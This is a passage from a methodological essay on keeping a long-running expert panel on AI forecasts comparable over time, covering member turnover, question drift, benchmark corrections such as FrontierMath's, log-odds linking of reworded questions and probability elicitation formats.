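Industry staff, already the group least likely to accept LEAP's invitation, were also the least likely to complete the second wave.

LEAP's comparison of its first and eighth waves includes 264 experts and superforecasters, about two-thirds of the 399 who completed at least one of the first three waves. The other third were missing from the comparison after only nine months, though some of them may have skipped a single survey and still be members.

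### What the average mixes together

Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts by a panel of changing composition*, warned economists about this problem and documented it in the US survey. They argued that plotting the average forecast over time mixes changes in individual forecasters' expectations with changes in who is answering. Clements quotes the conditions for safely ignoring this, which are that the organisers recruit at random from a stable population and that members' decisions to take part are unrelated to their beliefs. Engelberg and his co-authors knew of no evidence for either condition.

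They would probably be even harder to meet in an AI risk panel. A researcher who comes to believe that a catastrophe is near might leave academia to campaign about it and have no time for surveys. Another who decides that the subject is science fiction might resent spending 40 minutes on it. Both would leave because of their beliefs, and their departures would push the average in opposite directions, with no reason to expect the effects to cancel out.

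In this invented example, five people estimate the probability of some AI disaster:

| Person | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 3% |
| Ben | 4% | 5% |
| Chloe | 6% | 7% |
| David | 20% | Left the panel |
| Ella | Not yet a member | 1% |
| Mean | 8% | 4% |
| Median | 5% | 4% |

The mean halved even though everyone who answered twice became more worried. The median also fell, so using it instead of the mean doesn't solve the problem.

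Engelberg and colleagues preferred to study each forecaster's answers separately. On a chart of three returning members, a reader can see that all three lines rise. A chart of 300 lines would be unreadable, but the staff could report how many members raised their answers, how many lowered them and by how much.

For anyone who wants a single average, they recommended a sub-panel with fixed membership. Here that means Ana, Ben and Chloe, whose matched mean rose from 4% to 5%. The published mean fell by four points, so the change in membership lowered it by five. But the matched mean ignores David, the most worried person in the first wave, and Ella, the least worried in the second. A fixed sub-panel also shrinks the longer the period it covers. Nobody has answered every round of the ECB's survey, so a sub-panel covering all 25 years would have no members. Comparing two waves at a time avoids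 this, though the group then differs from one comparison to the next.

### Putting bounds on the missing answers

Another approach keeps everyone who answered in either wave and asks how far the missing answers could change the result. Let *x* be what Ella would have said in the first wave and *y* what David would have said in the second. The known answers add up to 32 in the first wave and 16 in the second, so for all five people:

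change in the mean = (16 + *y*)/5 − (32 + *x*)/5 = (*y* − *x* − 16)/5

If the missing answers could be anything from 0 to 100, the change lies between −23.2 points (David at 0 and Ella at 100) and +16.8 points (David at 100 and Ella at 0). This range requires no assumptions about David or Ella, but it is too wide to be useful.

Suppose instead that each missing answer is within two points of the answer that person did give. David's second answer would be between 18 and 22. Ella's first would be between 0 and 3, since a probability can't be negative. The change in the mean would then lie between −0.2 and +1.2 points, which rules out a large fall but not a tiny one.

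Bounds on the median are much tighter, because a single extreme answer can change the mean a lot but can only move the median to a neighbouring answer. With no assumptions about the missing answers, the median for all five people was between 4% and 6% in the first wave and between 3% and 5% in the second, so it changed by between −3 and +1 points. Under the two-point assumption, it rose by exactly one point. A panel on rare disasters has a strong reason to publish bounds on the median, because a few of its members may give very high probabilities.

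The result depends heavily on the assumption about missing members. As Clements describes it, Engelberg and colleagues assumed that these members' changes were no more extreme than those of members who answered both times. All three matched members in the example rose by one point, so this assumption puts David at 21% and Ella at 0%, and the mean rises by exactly one point, although three people are too few to justify such precision. Clements objects that the method treats a first-time respondent like a regular member who missed a wave, and that it could go wrong if absent members differ systematically from those who answered.

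Staff could choose a more defensible limit by studying members who skip a wave and come back. If nearly all of them give answers within two points of their previous ones, a two-point limit is reasonable for short absences. It is harder to justify for people who have left for good, because staff can't check how their views changed. Staff should set the limit before seeing the new answers, so that they aren't tempted to pick one that makes the latest change look conclusive.

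### Do joiners and leavers think differently?

How much any of this matters depends on whether those who come and go differ from those who stay. Clements tested this by scoring the forecasts in the 96 US surveys, with squared errors for point forecasts and a score for density forecasts that penalises probability placed far from the outcome more heavily than probability placed near it. The basic regression was:

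score = effect of the quarter + β × (1 for a joiner, 0 for anyone else) + error

Higher scores are worse, so a positive β means joiners were less accurate than other people forecasting in the same quarter. The quarter's effect matters because new members tended to arrive in groups, as in the spring of 1995, 1999 and 2005. A group that arrived during a recession would otherwise seem less skilled because recessions are hard to forecast. Clements ran a similar regression for leavers, people who answered none of the next eight surveys. With so few joiners and leavers, a handful of lucky forecasts could distort the results, so Clements also reassigned each quarter's scores at random 1,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone could produce.

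Joiners' first point forecasts were no less accurate than anyone else's. But when Clements allowed for joiners taking several surveys to learn, they did worse on inflation. Their density forecasts of inflation were also worse, which makes sense if few of them had filled in probability tables before. Leavers' last forecasts of growth in the current quarter had an average squared error about 50% larger than the baseline. Their density forecasts of inflation were worse too, but this difference disappeared when Clements allowed for each person's usual accuracy, so leavers may have been weaker forecasters all along.

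For a panel that measures belief, it matters more whether newcomers give higher or lower numbers. Clements's test for bias helps answer this because everyone in a given quarter is forecasting the same outcome, so a difference in average error is also a difference in average forecast. Most of these differences were small and statistically insignificant. The main exception was leavers' forecasts of current-quarter growth, which were about 0.04 percentage points lower than other people's. With 1.4 leavers among 39 respondents, that gap moves the average by roughly 0.001 points.

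Joiners did express more uncertainty about inflation in fourth-quarter surveys. The variance of their forecasts (a measure of the spread in their probabilities) was 0.24 higher, compared with a typical value of 0.49. If a quarter of a panel were new, a gap like this would raise average uncertainty by about 12%, even if no member had become less certain.

The small differences in average forecasts offer little reassurance for an AI panel, because economists forecasting growth in the current quarter have much less room to disagree than LEAP's experts do. In 2025, the top quarter of LEAP's experts expected AI-discovered drugs to earn most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%. If ten members of a 100-person panel who say 5% are replaced by ten who say 55%, the average rises by five points.

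Evidence from the euro area is more mixed. Oinonen and Paloviita (2017), in *How Informative are Aggregated Inflation Expectations?*, compared regular and irregular members of the ECB's panel and concluded that whether members take part may depend on their views or confidence. They nevertheless judged the averages a generally reliable guide to inflation expectations, and advised looking at individual answers especially when uncertainty is high. Clements mentions research by Víctor López-Pérez suggesting that fewer members reply when the outlook is uncertain, perhaps because forecasts then take more work, which would be one reason for that advice. If AI experts behave similarly, the fewest will reply after a shocking accident or a sudden advance, when governments most want to know what they think.

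Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, found that ECB panel members also differ systematically in how well they forecast. The panel's accuracy can therefore change with its membership, even if no individual gets better or worse.

### A good forecast can be a poor measure of change

Turnover also makes it harder to improve on the simple average. To give better forecasters more weight, a statistician needs to know how their errors move together, but two people who never answered in the same quarter have no errors to compare. Capistrán and Timmermann tested several solutions in simulations and on 14 economic series in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts* (2008).

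When every simulated forecaster answered every time, weights estimated from past errors did quite well, provided the panel was small relative to the number of surveys. With realistic gaps, they did worse than the simple average, because the statistician had to discard forecasters with short records. In the real data, the simple average beat most of the alternatives. The best rival kept everyone's forecasts and corrected the average for past bias:

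corrected forecast = *a* + *b* × simple average

The statistician estimates *a* and *b* from earlier forecasts and outcomes. This correction improved on the simple average for about half of the series. A risk panel could try it on questions about computing power or investment, but not on questions about catastrophe, because there are no past outcomes to estimate *a* and *b* from.

The simple average does not solve the problem of turnover. Capistrán and Timmermann sought the best forecast in each period, not the best measure of how opinion had changed. The simple average could be the best available forecast in each of two quarters even if it moved between them only because different people replied. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) argues that, in the ECB's panel, averaging whoever answers, rescaling the weights after dropping absent members, and filling gaps with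 improvised estimates can all create jumps unrelated to economic news. The paper develops Bayesian updating rules as an alternative.

Capistrán and Timmermann also tried a model for filling gaps. It treats each person's forecasts as a slowly changing view plus random noise, and uses the answers on either side of an absence to estimate the missing ones. Models like this could be useful for research on an AI panel but would be a poor basis for its main series. They need regular updating, and two analysts can reasonably choose different ones, whereas a reader in 2050 could check a matched average with a spreadsheet.

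### LEAP's first matched comparison

In the Forecasting Research Institute's matched comparison, the experts' mean forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose by 0.20 levels, from 7.86 to 8.06. The same people answered in both waves, so the increase can't have come from new members.

The share of matched experts who thought level 8, a technology of the century, was most likely grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice rose from level 7 to level 8. The public's mean hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. This is some evidence that people don't give higher answers just because they see a question again, although experts and the public might react to repetition differently.

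The people missing from the comparison could still matter. Suppose that it includes two-thirds of the original experts, the same share as for experts and superforecasters together. For the average of all the original experts to have stayed the same, the missing third would have had to lower their answers by 0.40 levels:

⅔ × 0.20 + ⅓ × (−0.40) = 0

The missing experts would have had to change their answers twice as much as the matched experts did, in the opposite direction. That could happen if, for example, people who were losing interest in AI also stopped answering surveys about it. This seems unlikely, but it would be much more plausible if the panel had lost two-thirds of its members, because the missing experts would then need to lower their answers by only 0.10 levels.

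A matched comparison can also make noise look like a change of mind. Over the nine months, about a quarter of participants moved by more than one level, some up and some down. Few people remember the exact probabilities they gave nine months earlier, and some would give different ones the following week. LEAP's organisers, or those of a new panel, could measure this noise by asking a random tenth of members the same question again two or three weeks later. If 10% of them moved by more than one level in that time, with little AI news, much of the individual movement over nine months would be noise. The rise in the average would be more trustworthy, since random changes in both directions tend to cancel out.

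### Working rules for a changing panel

The staff should recruit a few people at a time. A panel of 300 that loses members at the US survey's rate needs about 42 recruits a year, or ten or eleven per quarter. If the staff waited five years, they would have to replace about 159 people at once, more than half the panel, and the average could jump. Recruits should come in under the same entry rules as the founders. The staff should not match recruits to departing members' opinions, because that would artificially preserve the opinions of the founding year.

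**The terms of old and new members could overlap.** Members could serve for, say, six years, with one group leaving each year and its successors joining four waves before it leaves. Both groups would then answer the same questions at the same time, so any gap between them would reflect differences in membership rather than timing. The overlap would also give newcomers time to practise. Given Clements's evidence that forecasters learn from experience, the staff could leave recruits' first two answers out of the headline average.

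In *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging*, Wagner, Leissou and colleagues separate three causes of dropout: the staff can't find a member, can't get a reply, or get a refusal. AI experts change jobs often enough that a work email address is unreliable, so the panel should also hold a personal address and the name of someone who can pass on a message. In the US Health and Retirement Study, members who had named such a contact had a response rate 18.5 percentage points higher in 2018 than those who hadn't, and 28.1 points higher in 2022. Wagner and colleagues caution that the contacts may not be the cause, since committed members may be more willing to name one. They also cite research in which people who said they planned to move were much more likely to be hard to find later, so an AI panel could ask each member once a year whether they expect to change jobs.

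When a panelist stops responding, it is hard to tell whether they have left or are only taking a break. A fixed rule avoids arguments, and eight missed waves in a row is a sensible limit for a quarterly panel. The ECB uses this limit to define its active panel, and Clements uses it to identify leavers. Staff should keep sending invitations until a panelist reaches the limit.

**Panel staff should interview people who leave.** Some ECB forecasters left because their organisations merged, which probably had little to do with their views on inflation. On an AI panel, a member might leave because a new employer forbids outside forecasts, or because they have come to think the questions are pointless. A ten-minute interview should record the reason and ask for one last set of answers to the core questions. In the invented example, a final answer from David would have removed one of the two unknowns.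 Even if a member refuses, the staff can compare leavers' previous answers with those of people who stayed, and they should tell readers if the leavers had been much more worried on average.

**Each person should have a permanent number.** Documentation for the US survey mentions a suspicion that some recent forecasters received the identification numbers of earlier participants who had left, so Clements avoided the earliest data. An AI panel should never reuse a number. It should assign numbers to people rather than employers, and record each person's employer in a separate, dated field.

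Changes of membership can also distort comparisons between professions. LEAP's organisers assign experts to groups by the job they hold when they enrol, whatever list they came from. If a panel kept updating those groups, one change of job could move two averages at once. For example, three computer scientists might say 5%, 8% and 11%, and three industry employees might say 1%, 2% and 3%. If the first computer scientist then joins an AI company, the computer scientists' average rises from 8% to 9.5% and the industry average rises from 2% to 2.75%. Both groups appear more worried, but the average for all six people is still 5%. To avoid this, staff should measure change using people's original groups and use their current jobs only to describe opinion today.

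Each release should give the full series (the average for all respondents) beside the matched series (the change among matched members), with the number of people behind each figure and the bounds for everyone who answered in either wave. The two series can differ for a good reason. Suppose all 100 members of a panel always say 2%, and their successors, trained after an alarming accident, always say 6%. After half the members have been replaced, the full average is 4%, but the matched change has been zero in every wave. The profession has become more worried even though nobody has changed their mind. A ministry should look at the matched series if it wants to know whether new evidence is persuading experts, and at the full series if it wants to know what its current advisers are likely to believe, provided the recruits are a fair sample of people now entering the field.

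## Keeping a question comparable as the world changes

A matched panelist's two answers show a change of mind only if the question measured the same thing both times. Question drift has four sources: the wording, the instrument that measures the outcome, the surroundings in which the question appears, and the world the words refer to. The staff control the wording and the surroundings, but they seldom control the instrument and cannot control the world.

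### Four sources of drift

From 1992, the Philadelphia Fed's staff asked forecasters in the US survey once a year for the average "return" to ten-year Treasury bonds over the next decade. In the survey's documentation, the staff concede that this was always ambiguous. It could mean the return on one bond bought on the survey date and held to maturity, or the average return on bonds bought continually over ten years. In 2014 they began asking for the average yield instead. They warn that the change "may or may not" have affected the answers, but they don't estimate the size of any effect. That would be hard to do now because they switched everyone to the new wording at once.

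The measurement behind a forecasting question can change even when the question's wording stays the same. METR's time horizon, which LEAP's panelists have forecast, is the length of task that an AI model can complete with a given reliability. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which cut its estimates of recent models' horizons at 50% reliability by up to 20% even though the models themselves had not changed.

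Anything panelists see alongside a question can affect their answers. When LEAP's organisers asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist, they showed panelists a current figure of 2%, taken from an early version of an economics paper. Murphy and colleagues explain that the figure in a later version was about 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, which is nine times the original figure but only a little over four times the revised one. If the organisers repeat the question with the new figure, some panelists may raise their forecasts only because the starting point has doubled.

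A question's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. The US survey's original measure of after-tax corporate profits jumped whenever a new tax law changed the rules on depreciation, so "profits" before and after a reform were different quantities. The staff replaced it with an adjusted measure in 2006. AI risk questions that mention money have the same problem. With inflation of 2.3% a year, $100 billion in 2050 would buy what about $58 billion buys in 2026. A question about AI accidents causing $100 billion in damage would therefore cover smaller and smaller accidents over time, unless it specified which year's dollars to use.

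### What the US survey changed

After more than fifty years, few of the survey's original series still measure exactly what they did in 1968. The main changes in the Philadelphia Fed's documentation are these:

| Series | Earlier measure | Later measure | First survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Gross national product (GNP) | GDP | First quarter of 1992 |
| Real output | Fixed price weights | Chain-weighted | First quarter of 1996 |
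| Corporate bond yield | A Treasury series for new, high-grade bonds | Moody's Aaa yield | Fourth quarter of 1990 |
| Corporate profits after tax | Unadjusted | Adjusted for inventories and depreciation | First quarter of 2006 |
| Ten-year outlook for Treasury bonds | "Return" | "Yield" | First quarter of 2014 |

GNP counts what a country's residents produce anywhere in the world, while GDP counts what anyone produces inside its borders. The older method of adding up cars, haircuts and everything else used one year's prices throughout, while chain-weighting keeps updating the prices.

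These changes also affected the question that most resembles one about AI risk. Since 1968, forecasters have estimated the probability of a fall in real output for the current quarter and each of the next four. The measure of output has changed from fixed-weighted GNP to fixed-weighted GDP and then to chain-weighted GDP. The series is still useful because the three measures usually rise and fall together. Different definitions of an AI catastrophe may agree much less closely.

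Real output also needs a base year, the year whose prices serve as the yardstick. The survey used ten of them between 1968 and 2021, starting with 1958 and ending with 2012. The staff never rescale old forecasts, so anyone who plots the forecast level of real GDP across a change of base year will see a jump that no forecaster predicted. They avoid this by publishing growth rates, which they calculate within a single survey:

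growth = 100 × [(forecast for this quarter / last quarter's value)⁴ − 1]

Suppose last quarter's output was 5,000 and the forecast for this quarter is 5,050, so annualised growth is 4.1%. If a new base year raises both numbers by a fifth, to 6,000 and 6,060, growth is still 4.1%. When price weights were fixed, a new base year did more than rescale the figures, but calculating growth still removes most of its effect. An AI panel can use the same approach by asking, where possible, about changes relative to a figure printed in the same questionnaire.

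The documentation describes the breaks in a separate list of caveats. One is that many forecasters didn't follow the Treasury's corporate bond series, so they forecast similar yields instead, which could differ from it by as much as half a percentage point. Experts who don't know a benchmark may likewise answer about one they do know.

In the first quarters of 1985, 1986 and 1990, the annual questions mistakenly covered the previous year and the current one, instead of the current year and the next. The staff can't tell from the old records whether the probability questions in 1985 and 1986 had the same error. A stored copy of each questionnaire would have shown whether they did. The staff also can't be certain that forecasters use the right formulas for growth, though they check answers for consistency, contact anyone whose figures look wrong, and send everyone the definitions again each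 year.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

The AI Impacts surveys are now mainly of historical interest as forecasts, but they are still the best example of how wording can change answers. Sarma and colleagues point out that in the 2023 survey, the median date for "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 median for high-level machine intelligence. The machine intelligence question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the full automation question asked the same about every occupation. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so both events should happen at about the same time.

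Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to a need for economic deployment as well as capability. But respondents to both questions were told to think about feasibility, not adoption. Some may have thought about adoption anyway, since "automation of labor" suggests factories and offices more than "machine intelligence" does. The preceding questions also differed. Before answering about all occupations, respondents considered several particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about that job first may have made a distant date seem more natural.

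The answer format had a smaller effect. AI Impacts asked some people for the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked others for the probability after fixed numbers of years. The second format tends to produce later dates. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move the result for a single definition by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the 13-year shift in the median for machine intelligence between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts used both formats each time, so the format can't explain that shift. But someone comparing surveys that used different formats could find a shift of the same size even if nobody had changed their mind.

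Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT came out, and AI Impacts went from inviting researchers who had published in two venues to inviting those who had published in six. According to Murphy and colleagues, the questions were only slightly modified from those used in 2016. Rapid progress in AI is probably the main reason for the earlier dates.

### Defining AGI for a panel that will outlive the definition

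In LEAP's eighth wave, panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Human performance is fixed at its 2025 level, and the system must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

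Fixing the year used to measure human performance is a good idea, because a definition based on current performance would keep raising the standard as AI improved. For example, a lawyer with an AI assistant might do twice as much work in 2035 as in 2025. The drawback of a fixed year is that a panelist recruited in 2045 may never have worked with an unassisted lawyer, and memories of 2025 will vary. The founders could preserve the 2025 standard by storing a few hundred real work assignments from that year, along with what good professionals produced and how long they took.

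The cost test can still drift because the Institute's wording ties performance, but not wages, to 2025. If a hypothetical job pays $100 an hour and an AI system does it for $400, the system costs four times as much as the worker and passes. If competition from AI then pushes the wage down to $60, the same system costs 6.7 times as much and fails. The founders could prevent this by also fixing the wage in inflation-adjusted dollars.

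In a footnote to the same post, the Institute describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher human standard but drops the cost limit, the 2025 date and the requirement to cover every occupation. A panelist could give an earlier or later date in response, depending on which difference matters most to them. The post doesn't say which wording the panelists saw. The main text's version is more likely because it is much more detailed, but a researcher repeating the question in 2036 would need to be certain. Every published result should include the exact question, copied from the questionnaire rather than retyped.

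The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, expected this in 2050. A panelist who gave exactly those two answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 80% × 50% = 40%. The AI Impacts median of 2047 does not assume that the event ever happens, so the two dates differ in this condition as well as in their definitions.

### Benchmarks that break or run out

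LEAP's first wave included a question about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Panelists forecast the best score that any AI model would achieve by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. The best score in April 2025 was 19%, and the median expert expected 75% by the start of 2031. Murphy and colleagues explain that if Epoch AI altered the problems, the Institute would pay to test the latest models on the April 2025 version. If that proved impossible, it would ask at least three outside experts to settle the result.

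This rule seems a careful way to keep the question fixed, but it could tie the forecast to a flawed version of the benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. In June it released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), after addressing errors in 42% of problems. If a third of the original problems are unanswerable as marked, a perfect mathematician would score about 67% on the April 2025 version, and the median expert's forecast of 75% might be out of reach however good AI becomes. These figures include a harder tier that LEAP's question excludes, so the true ceiling may be somewhat different.

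When a benchmark is corrected, it is also possible to measure how much the correction shifted scores. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports Epoch AI's finding that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. Epoch AI also tested a selection of older models on the new version. The panel's staff can use models with scores on both versions to estimate what an old score would be on the new one, and the stable ranking suggests that both versions measure much the same ability.

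METR has handled its own changes well. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page keeps the original results beside those from a larger set of tasks, and provides the data and code. This matters because a correction can change the trend as well as the level. The curve-fitting mistake, for example, had less effect on older models. As an invented illustration, suppose the horizon had appeared to grow from one hour to ten in two years, and a correction reduced only the second figure, to eight. The doubling time would rise from 7.2 months to 8.0, which would noticeably change a panelist's extrapolation to 2030.

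Saturation is harder to repair. A test saturates when the best models solve nearly everything in it, and the remaining failures are little help in measuring how capable those models are. METR reports that as its tasks become too easy, its results depend more on choices in the analysis. Saturation also leaves panelists almost no room to express rising expectations, because once the best score is 95%, every forecast of a future record has to fall between 95% and 100%.

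When a benchmark saturates, researchers usually replace it with a new one. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 mathematical problems, still open in August 2026, that AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. A score on these problems has no obvious equivalent on the old scale. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. At that rate, a twenty-year panel would go through about ten of them, so no benchmark belongs among the core questions. The staff can use benchmarks in topical questions and end each series when its benchmark saturates.

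### Changing a question without losing the series

The safest approach is to freeze very little of the survey. Each core question should describe an outcome people will still care about in thirty years, such as deaths or damage, without naming a company, product or test. Staff should treat everything on the screen as part of the frozen question, including the background text, starting figures, order of options and preceding questions.

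Every version of a question needs a number, even when the change looks trivial. According to the change log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page, the group gave the benchmark a new version number after deciding to accept runs in which up to 2% of samples failed, and again after routine software upgrades. A panel could use two-part numbers, changing the first part when the question describes a different event (version 2.0) and the second when only its presentation changes (version 2.1).

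When a core question has to change, the staff should run the old and new versions in the same wave and assign members to them at random. If members volunteered for the new version, the volunteers might be those who follow AI most closely. In an invented example, 150 members answer the old version and 150 answer the new one. The old wording gives 12% and the new wording 18%.

The staff could subtract six percentage points from all later answers, but an answer of 4% would then become −2%. Log-odds avoid this. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

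old wording: ln(0.12 / 0.88) = −1.992

new wording: ln(0.18 / 0.82) = −1.516

gap: −1.516 − (−1.992) = 0.476, or about 0.48

Some years later, the panel gives 22% on the new wording. Its log-odds are ln(0.22 / 0.78) = −1.266. Subtracting the gap gives −1.742, or a probability of about 15%. In the old question's terms, the panel's estimate has risen from 12% to 15%. A reader who ignored the change of wording would think it had almost doubled, from 12% to 22%. The same adjustment turns a new answer of 4% into 2.5%, and it can never produce a probability below zero.

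A single overlap wave leaves the gap quite uncertain. Suppose each group's figure is its members' average log-odds, converted back to a probability, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.2 in log-odds. The 95% confidence interval for the gap then runs from about 0.20 to 0.75. The later 22% could correspond to between 12% and 19% on the old wording, so the staff couldn't be sure that opinion had risen at all.

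A second wave helps a great deal if the two groups swap versions, because each member then answers both wordings and permanent differences between people no longer add noise to the comparison. A general rise in worry between the waves makes the gap look too large in one group and too small in the other, so averaging the two groups' gaps cancels it out. If each member's answers vary from wave to wave with a standard deviation of only 0.5, the interval for the gap narrows to between 0.40 and 0.56, and the 22% corresponds to between 14% and 16%. Some members will remember their earlier answer and try to be consistent with it, which would make the gap look too small. The staff can check for this by seeing whether the gap between the groups is smaller in the second wave than in the first, when nobody had seen the other version.

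Four quarterly waves allow two swaps and take a year. Each member sees only one version at a time, so nobody has to answer an extra question. On LEAP's annual schedule, the same overlap would take four years, so its organisers would do better to run a special series of closely spaced waves whenever they change an important question. They have tested the effects of default values and option order, and they plan further experiments with wording.

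The staff should publish the estimated gap, its margin of error, the dates of the overlap and the individual answers used to estimate the gap. They should also leave the original series unchanged and put the converted figures in a separate column, so that an analyst in 2050 with a better conversion method can apply it to the original answers.

### When the link fails

A link assumes that the gap between two wordings stays the same on whatever scale the staff have chosen. The AI Impacts results allow a rough test of this assumption. In 2022 the median dates were 2060 for machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation, a gap of 104 years. In 2023 the median date for full automation was 2116, and subtracting 104 years from it would have given 2012 as the expected date for machine intelligence.

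Ratios work much better here. In 2022 the expected wait was 142 years for full automation and 38 years for machine intelligence, a ratio of 3.7. Dividing the 2023 survey's 93-year wait for full automation by 3.7 gives 25 years, or 2048, close to the actual median of 2047 for machine intelligence. The match may be partly luck, because this is only one comparison. Still, it shows that a link can be absurd on one scale and accurate on another, and that the staff need more than one overlap to find out which scale to trust.

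No scale can reliably convert answers between two wordings if the probabilities of the events they describe can change separately. Suppose a panel replaces a question about any AI-driven disaster with one about disasters in which an AI system acts without human instructions. At first, members put the chance of an autonomous disaster at 4% and of one caused by human misuse at 8%. If the two never happen together, the old question gives 12% and the new one gives 4%. Later, members raise their estimate for autonomous disasters to 10% but leave the one for misuse at 8%. The old question would now give 18%, but applying the original odds ratio between the two questions converts the new 10% into about 27%, as if members had also become more worried about misuse. It would be better to ask about the two kinds of disaster separately, so that staff can still reconstruct the old total.

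Turnover can also make a link between two wordings unreliable, because the founders may read a phrase differently from people who trained ten years later. A gap between the wordings measured among the founders may then not apply to their successors. The gap may also differ between computer scientists and economists, in which case changing the panel's mix of fields would change the average gap. Another problem is that some experts will answer 0%, which has no log-odds. The staff would have to replace it with a small number such as 0.01%, and for very rare events the choice of that number could affect the result more than the wording does.

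Errors also accumulate with each change to a question. If the staff change a question five times and use a single overlap wave each time, with the margins of error in the earlier example, a converted figure of 15% could represent anything from 9% to 24%. Repeating the overlap every five years or so, even when nothing has changed, would show whether an old link still holds.

### Deciding whether a change is worth it

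A core question sometimes needs rewording, because answers to an ambiguous question can stop being comparable over time even if its wording never changes. Suppose half of a panel reads "return to Treasury bonds" in a way that suggests 3% and the other half in a way that suggests 5%, so the average answer is 4%. If new recruits favour the second reading and its share rises to 70%, the average rises to 4.4%, although nobody's expectations for the bond market have changed.

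Panelists can also appear to disagree about AI when they are only interpreting a question differently. LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of seven famous mathematical problems. Murphy and colleagues found that panelists with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help, while those with low forecasts tended to require more. Forecasters interpreted a question about AI in schools in opposite ways, and the organisers dropped it from their analysis. That was sensible, and little was lost because the question had no earlier forecasts to compare.

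The scenario question from LEAP's first wave is harder to keep comparable. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that panelists probably misread it, because it was long and complicated and didn't remind them that they were predicting the panel's future answers. titotal would replace it with a direct question about the probability of each scenario, plus separate questions that the organisers can score. Another critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objects that even the "slow" scenario describes something close to AGI, while Murphy and colleagues describe it as a plateau near current abilities. If careful readers can disagree this much about the lowest option, its label will probably mean something different again by 2030.

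The organisers maintained that their main findings stood. They also see the chance to "improve and adjust" repeated questions as an advantage of a long panel, and they should use it soon to ask the scenario question more directly. The question has so little history that changing it now would sacrifice almost no comparable data, and randomly splitting respondents between the two versions once would show how many people had misread the original. If the organisers waited until 2040, comparing fifteen years of earlier answers with later ones would depend on a single estimate of how much the new wording changed people's answers.

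The longer a question has been in use, the stronger the evidence staff should require before changing it. During the first year, evidence that a tenth of members misunderstand a question is enough to justify rewriting it. After ten years, staff should change a core question only if the outcome has become impossible to measure, members' interpretations of the question are shifting, or the answer no longer bears on any decision. They should keep a clumsy phrase if everyone reads it the same way. If a minister wants a more popular definition of AGI, staff can add a topical question that uses it and leave the core question unchanged.

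## Asking for a probability distribution

After settling a question's wording, the staff have to choose the form of the answer. A single number can hide how confident a panelist is, as it did in LEAP's first wave, when panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario of AI progress in 2030. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post pointed out that someone who saw a 51% chance that 30% of panelists would choose the slow scenario should give the same answer, 30%, as someone who was 99% sure of it.

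LEAP asked experts for more than a single estimate of the share of work hours that will be AI-assisted in 2030. Murphy and colleagues report a median forecast of 18%, but the median expert also saw a one-in-four chance of 9% or less and the same chance of more than 28%. A labour ministry that prepared only for 18% would ignore both lower and higher outcomes that experts consider quite likely.

One probability is enough for a yes-or-no event with a single deadline, because the chance that it happens also gives the chance that it doesn't. But most questions about AI risk are also about when something will happen or how bad it will be, and those need several numbers.

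### One belief in four formats

Suppose that at the start of 2027 an invented panelist, Farah, considers when an AI accident will first kill at least 1,000 people. She believes this:

| Period | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 10% |
| 2031–2040 | 20% |
| 2041–2050 | 10% |
| 2051–2070 | 20% |
| 2071–2100 | 10% |
| After 2100 or never | 30% |

Within each period up to 2100, she thinks every year is equally likely. Her answer depends on how the staff ask:

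| Format | Farah's answer |
|---|---|
| Probabilities for preset bins | The table above |
| Probabilities by fixed dates | 10% by 2030, 30% by 2040, 40% by 2050, 70% by 2100 |
| Dates at fixed probabilities | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2060, 90% never |
| Quantiles, on condition that it happens by 2100 | 70% that it happens; if so, 25% by 2034, 50% by 2045, 75% by 2063 |

Farah believes the same thing throughout, but a journalist looking for one date could report 2060, or 2045 if they overlooked the condition in the last row.

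Bins show the shape of a belief, including gaps and double peaks, but the staff have to guess in advance which range will matter. Bins work well when the outcomes are named categories. LEAP uses them for its scale of technologies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average expert in the eighth wave put 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10, the highest level.

Asking for quantiles lets panelists choose their own range, which helps with quantities that might grow tenfold, such as investment. LEAP usually asks for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. When the outcome is a date, asking for quantiles means asking for the year by which the event has a given chance of happening. This works poorly for events that may never happen, because a panelist may think the chance will never reach, say, 90%.

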